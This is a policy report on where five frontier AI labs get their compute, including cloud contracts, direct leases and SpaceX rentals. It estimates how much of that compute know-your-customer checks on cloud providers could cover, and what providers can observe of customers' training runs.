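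Anthropic may well use this option, because it plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with its own dedicated capacity as that becomes available. It hasn't named the seller of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute it bought in the third quarter. In the same quarter, SpaceX received $5.03 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue, from "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The amounts nearly match, but that doesn't prove all of the short-term compute came from SpaceX.

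SpaceX has at least as much reason as Anthropic to worry about a cancellation. By Cape Fear Advisors' measure, a year of Anthropic's payments at the full rate would equal 63% of SpaceX's revenue. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else or return them to its own lab. If its own lab took them, there would be no outside customer to check.

Even Google, the largest owner of accelerators, has agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX. Google could use these chips for its own models or for its cloud customers. In principle, some of the compute Anthropic gets through Google could come from a SpaceX data centre.

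### OpenAI

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so there is much less information about its contracts. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed deals, slightly more than it counts for Anthropic, and finds no cancellation terms for most of them.

| Supplier | Approximate value of OpenAI's contracts |
|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion |
| All others, including CoreWeave | $42 billion |

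OpenAI's contract with Oracle is for Stargate. Its contract with Microsoft dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and agreed to buy more Azure services. The Amazon figure of $138 billion is the $248 billion that AIStockWire lists for OpenAI and Anthropic together, minus Anthropic's $110 billion. OpenAI's commitments to CoreWeave total up to $18.4 billion.

Nearly all of this money goes to cloud providers. OpenAI used to rely mainly on Microsoft but has since added more providers without leaving any of the large ones. A regulator would now have to add up compute from at least four providers to know how much OpenAI has.

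OpenAI's chip deals could change this. In October 2025, OpenAI announced plans with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators by the end of 2029. The same month, it agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. At the Monarch campus's prices, the processors for 16 gigawatts would cost more than $550 billion. The table leaves only $42 billion for other suppliers, so AIStockWire's total can't include the full value of these plans.

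An agreement to use a company's chips leaves open who will own them. OpenAI could buy them, lease them through a financing vehicle as Anthropic does, or have Oracle or Microsoft install them and rent them to OpenAI. OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025, so this choice could eventually affect its dependence on cloud companies more than all its existing sites do.

The sites known so far don't suggest that OpenAI is starting to own the chips it uses. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. SoftBank is due to own those at two other Stargate sites, under arrangements closer to a direct lease than to a normal cloud contract.

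### Meta

Meta is moving towards renting cloud compute. AIStockWire counts $65.2 billion in compute contracts that Meta has signed, nearly as much as its capital spending in 2025. That money is spread over several years, so Meta still spends much more on its own data centres than on renting.

### Signed commitments and working capacity

Anthropic's $900.9 billion would pay for almost 23 years of compute at the rate it was spending in the third quarter of 2026. It expects to incur $70.7 billion of that in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The last obligations run to 2045.

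Anthropic's working capacity is growing much more slowly than the totals suggest. Parekh gives 1.4 gigawatts for 2025, 5 for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and more than 15 for 2028. The 2027 and 2028 figures depend on sites that developers have not finished. According to Sean, Microsoft, an Anthropic supplier, told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was delayed.

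Some of the commitments may never turn into working chips. In the first amendment, Anthropic said that $213.8 billion, or 24% of its total at the time, came from arrangements that could be terminated or that depended on conditions such as financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Anthropic expected to pay $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027. That is too little to include SpaceX's fees after the spring, so the uncertain part of its commitments may exceed $213.8 billion.

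Financing is the condition most likely to cause trouble. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with those companies, but CoreWeave's rising borrowing costs are consistent with his claim. If neoclouds can't borrow, Anthropic could end up renting from SpaceX for longer than it intends.

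Direct leases probably made up less than 10% of Anthropic's 5 gigawatts in December. A single facility the size of the Kentucky lease would be 8%. Anthropic's order for about a gigawatt of Broadcom TPUs, due in 2026, gives a rough upper limit of a fifth. Reaching that limit would have required every chip to be installed at direct sites by December, when most of the sites were still unfinished.

### Whether labs are leaving the cloud

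On this evidence, frontier labs are staying in the cloud. Anthropic has gone furthest towards an alternative, but it must still pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft about $34 billion a year into 2033. OpenAI has added cloud suppliers, Meta has started to rent on a large scale, and SpaceX has begun to sell compute. Cloud companies probably supplied a larger share of the frontier labs' compute in late 2026 than a year earlier.

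Judging by the contracts, this could reverse from 2027 or 2028. Most of Anthropic's direct capacity opens then, and some of it is meant to replace compute from SpaceX, a single provider that could check what its customer does. If direct leases reach a third of Anthropic's compute and OpenAI does the same with its Broadcom and AMD chips, about a third of what the two labs now rent from cloud companies would come from landlords, financing vehicles and contractors instead, and the labs would still own hardly any of it.

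## What customer checks by cloud providers could reach

At the end of 2025, a rule making cloud companies check their outside customers would have covered about 48% of the five frontier developers' compute. A broader definition of a provider could raise this to 100%, but all the added compute belongs to companies that would be checking their own labs. Direct leases could lower the 48% share over the next few years unless the rule also applies to the companies that host the chips or lease them out.

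### The case for checking at the cloud

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to run checks like those banks use against money laundering (*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, 2023). A provider would establish who owns and controls a customer and roughly what it wants the compute for. The checks would be required above a threshold of total operations. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting this threshold near the amount used to train models like GPT-4. The provider would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

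Cloud companies suit this job because they already bill by the chip-hour and can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after approving its export. Heim and colleagues expanded the idea into four roles for providers: protecting models and data from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and refusing compute to those who break the rules.

Neither paper gives a figure for how much frontier training takes place on rented chips. Egan and Heim assumed that most developers couldn't practically build and run their own data centres, so the provider would usually be a cloud company. They raised the possibility of extending the checks to in-house compute, but thought this would probably need extra presidential authority. Heim and colleagues noted that the most advanced research took place "at or with" the hyperscalers, including some that mainly supply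 themselves, such as Meta. They preferred the term "compute provider" to "cloud" because it covers these companies too, and argued that a developer shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal.

Egan and Heim's basic scheme would reach about half of the five labs' compute, and Heim and colleagues' definition would reach all of it. Most AI developers probably do rent compute, as Egan and Heim said, but a handful of companies hold most frontier compute, and three of the top five mainly use their own chips or their parent company's.

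More recent work has mostly kept the assumption without measuring it. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls the cloud the primary platform for building and training frontier AI, a description that fits best if it includes the data centres that cloud companies use for their own labs. Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, describes cloud compute as more than sufficient for training frontier models. This shows that developers can rent enough compute, but not how many do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that hyperscalers will keep leading even if training spreads over many sites, but they could do so using chips they don't rent out.

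In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) comes closest to questioning the assumption. Ansari rates cloud companies' records as usable today but notes that they don't cover compute on a developer's own premises and that nobody combines them across providers. No published estimate of coverage seems to exist yet, although Epoch AI's figures for the five labs now make one possible.

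### Coverage under four definitions

The table is this report's own calculation from Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025. Each row extends the rule to one more company.

| Who counts as a provider | Labs added | Compute covered (H100e) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies, for outside customers only | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2.93 million | 48% |
| Also Google, when it supplies its own lab | Google DeepMind | 4.52 million | 74% |
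| Also SpaceX, when it supplies its own lab | SpaceXAI | 5.13 million | 84% |
| Also Meta, which has no cloud business | Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6.13 million | 100% |

The calculation simplifies by treating each lab's compute as either all rented or all in-house. Uncertainty about Meta has the largest effect on the third row. At the two ends of Epoch AI's interval for Meta's lab, the 84% would become 89% or 76%.

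American law covers none of this compute. CNAS found that, as of June 2026, cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers. Both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed one, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Providers therefore have to find out where a customer's parent is based, but the licence requirement does not apply to the five labs in the table, which are all American.

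Reaching the first 48% would mean requiring cloud providers to check domestic customers. Heim and colleagues expected this to need new legislation. The emergency powers behind earlier proposals apply only to foreign persons, and the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies but doesn't set up ongoing verification.

The reach of customer checks also depends on which providers a law names. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development, gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples of companies that would check users. A rule limited to those three would miss Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX. It would cover only about a quarter of Anthropic's annual spending commitments for compute, a total that includes direct leases and the SpaceX contract, and about half of OpenAI's signed contracts by value.

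To cover the second row, the law would have to treat a company's own lab as a customer. Google would already be a covered provider, so this is mostly a matter of wording. But internal use may not produce an invoice, so the law would have to specify other records, such as logs of which team used which cluster.

Covering SpaceX requires the same wording, and SpaceX must also count as a provider. It wasn't yet selling compute at the end of 2025, so the third row applies its 2026 status as a provider to the 2025 fleet. A law that defined providers by what they do would have covered SpaceX automatically once it began renting compute to Anthropic. But if Anthropic and Google stopped renting from SpaceX and it took back all its chips, the law could no longer cover it, and coverage would return to 74%.

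Meta is the hardest to include. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that some people class Meta as a "quasi-hyperscaler" because its data centres are as extensive as the big cloud companies' but mainly support its own applications. To cover Meta, the law would have to impose duties on owners of large clusters, whether or not anyone else uses them. A 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, did this by requiring owners to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. The government would have learned that a cluster existed and where it was, but not what anyone trained on it.

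### What direct leases would do to the figures

Under a direct lease, no single company has the role that Amazon has at Anthropic's Indiana campus. The next table applies different amounts of direct leasing to the end-2025 fleet, assuming the rule binds only cloud companies. The last two rows are illustrations, since direct leases probably supplied less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute in December 2026.

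| Compute held through direct leases | Coverage of cloud customers |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| A tenth of Anthropic's | 46% |
| A third of Anthropic's | 41% |
| A third of Anthropic's and of OpenAI's | 32% |

In the last case, every row of the earlier table would fall by 16 percentage points, and coverage would be only 84% even with Meta included.

A law could restore the lost coverage by binding one of the other companies involved. The company that runs the machines would be the best choice, because it can see the power they draw, the traffic between them and how long they run. The landlord and the chip lessor may know little about how anyone uses the chips.

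Egan and Heim partly anticipated this by suggesting that the scheme could extend to companies that provide computing hardware, again with extra authority. Heim and colleagues focused on companies that both own and operate data centres, but under a direct lease, one company may own the data centre while another operates it.

### What a provider can see of a dedicated site

Coverage measures only whether some company has a duty to check, not how much that company could learn. Heim and colleagues examined what providers already collect, partly by interviewing six of them, and how easily a customer could disguise it.

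| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Partly, for example with false documents |
| Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Usually | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| How busy each chip is | Sometimes | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code, training data and model | No | Doesn't arise |

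The first two rows are easy to check at a dedicated site, but they provide little information about any particular training run. Anthropic's Indiana campus had about 471,000 H100e at the end of 2025. At peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 30 hours, so warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold that size would go off almost immediately. Over 90 days, the chips could perform at most about 7 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 14 times the number used to train Grok 4.

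Network traffic can narrow this down by showing which servers work together. If 400,000 H100e ran as four blocks that exchanged almost no data, the largest run probably used no more than 100,000 of them. Techniques that let distant clusters train together with little communication would weaken that inference.

A provider could also try to classify its customers' workloads. Frontier pre-training tends to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with little traffic to the outside internet. One set of classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers trying to fool them.

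Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier training runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags would be false. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and using the classifier to decide which declarations need a closer look. Since there are only a few very large customers, this seems manageable.

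Some customers rent "bare metal" servers, on which they install all the software themselves. The provider then has less access to the chips' internal counters, though it still controls the network. It is unclear which frontier labs rent servers this way.

Reinforcement learning makes classification harder still. Developers now do a lot of it after pre-training, and the model generates large numbers of answers in the process, which can look much like inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that some oversight of this later compute will probably be necessary but would be more intrusive, because someone has to learn what the compute is for.

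A provider can't currently confirm which model a customer trained, on what data, or whether it ran a required safety test. Secure areas built into some chips could eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing its code, but this isn't ready for routine use. Forcing providers to open the data instead could be unconstitutional in the United States. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines the First and Fourth Amendment problems with monitoring that requires access to encrypted data or a way to decrypt it.

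Critics also object to identity checks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that know-your-customer rules for the cloud are incompatible with privacy regulation. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers every cloud customer, but much less so for a rule about frontier training, because the customers are a few large companies and privacy laws mainly protect individuals.

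### Providers with a stake in their customers

All coverage above 48% would come from companies checking themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer within the same firm, or with close financial ties, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. A regulator would therefore have less reason to trust the records that raise coverage from 48% to 100%.

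Even within the 48%, providers have limited independence from their customers. Forlini reports from Anthropic's prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the company with compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Such ties are common across the industry. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) describes hyperscalers selling compute to AI developers, distributing their models and investing in them. Requiring chip suppliers to carry out checks wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, since ProMarket reports that Nvidia has become a major investor in several labs, including OpenAI.

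Some providers also depend heavily on one lab's payments. SpaceX, for example, apparently gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic. Refusing Anthropic a training run would be expensive for SpaceX and, without a legal order, might breach its contract. Heim and colleagues say the government would need formal rules for when a developer can have compute at a given scale. Such rules would also protect a provider from being blamed for a refusal.

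Competition creates the opposite incentive. Google's cloud division might be willing to report a violation by Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. But a duty to monitor training would also give providers a reason to look more closely at a competitor's business. A rule could limit this by requiring providers to send their records directly to a regulator and keep them from their own AI labs.

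Satellite images and permits would make it hard for a provider to hide a large site. A provider could much more easily misreport what the chips were doing, which is what outside evidence is worst at showing.

The proposed remedies are mostly borrowed from finance. Egan and Heim suggest rewards for whistleblowers and large penalties for providers that deliberately break the rules. Banks largely ignored American reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, when regulators didn't enforce them, and reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. For in-house compute, Heim and colleagues also suggest that the regulator carry out direct inspections. Tech Policy Press' *What Regulators Should Do About the AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* proposes that cloud companies disclose how much revenue comes from companies they have invested in. These disclosures are meant to address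 financial risk, but they would also help a regulator decide which providers to inspect first.

### Putting the duties on developers

If the provider and the lab are the same company, a regulator might as well deal with the lab directly. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers notify the government before a frontier training run, report their large data centres and share the results of safety tests.

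*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes going further by regulating frontier companies instead of their individual models. It argues that thresholds designed for pre-training missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to later training. Such a rule would cover Meta and Google in the same way as OpenAI, and a lab couldn't escape it by leasing chips directly. On coverage alone, duties on developers are clearly better than customer checks.

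According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud records could fill part of this gap. If OpenAI reported a training run at Abilene, a regulator could ask Oracle whether enough chips had worked together for long enough to carry it out. For a DeepMind run, the records would come from another part of Google, so the check would be less independent.

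The two approaches therefore work best together, and few companies would be involved. A regulator would deal with five American labs and perhaps a dozen important suppliers. Egan and Heim expected only a small number of customers at a small number of providers to meet their threshold, and those providers can generally afford the checks. These numbers could grow if the threshold stays fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, but one company can train many models, so the number of companies to supervise should grow more slowly.

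Cloud providers already have most of the necessary records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a provider could calculate each customer's total compute use from billing records and logs. Providers would report these totals to the Commerce Department or accredited auditors twice a year, and they would need a way to share information with each other. These reports would be useful for auditing a lab's own statements but too infrequent to stop a training run. At a third of its peak speed, Anthropic's Indiana campus in October 2026 could have completed about 17 runs the size of Grok 4's between two reports.

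### Known labs and unknown newcomers

An identity check adds almost nothing for a known lab, because everyone knows that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. The government does gain a second record of how much compute these labs use and, if the law allows it, a way to cut them off.

The case for checks is stronger for a developer nobody has heard of. It would be unlikely to notify a regulator if it wanted to stay hidden, and the regulator wouldn't know to ask. But if it has to rent, a cloud company will know about it before training begins. To reach such developers reliably, the rule has to bind every company that could supply a large enough cluster, including neoclouds, SpaceX and firms that sublet chips they don't need.

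A provider would be unlikely to miss such a customer. Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and a run of 10²⁶ operations costs far more. Egan and Heim also expect few customers to be near the threshold. A newcomer could try to stay below it by splitting the work among providers, but would need more than ten of them to hide a run ten times the threshold.

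A provider that notices a customer may still not know who is behind it. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. Issues in Science and Technology reports that this came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. A sales team mainly needs to know that a customer can pay. Egan and Heim's checks would also cover the customer's owners, directors and source of money, and anyone to whom it sublets the chips.

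Domestic customer checks would miss a newcomer that bought its own chips, as DeepSeek did for V3, or rented from a provider in a country without such rules. Tracking chip sales would help with purchases, and international agreements would help with foreign rentals.

A developer could also use less compute by downloading a strong open-weight model and training it further, which takes far fewer chips than a frontier run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument by Alexander that such models make control through compute partly obsolete, because people can run them without relying on a few cloud companies. Lowering the threshold for checks would catch some of these developers, but it would also mean checking many more ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 165 models at a threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, about twice as many as at 10²⁶.
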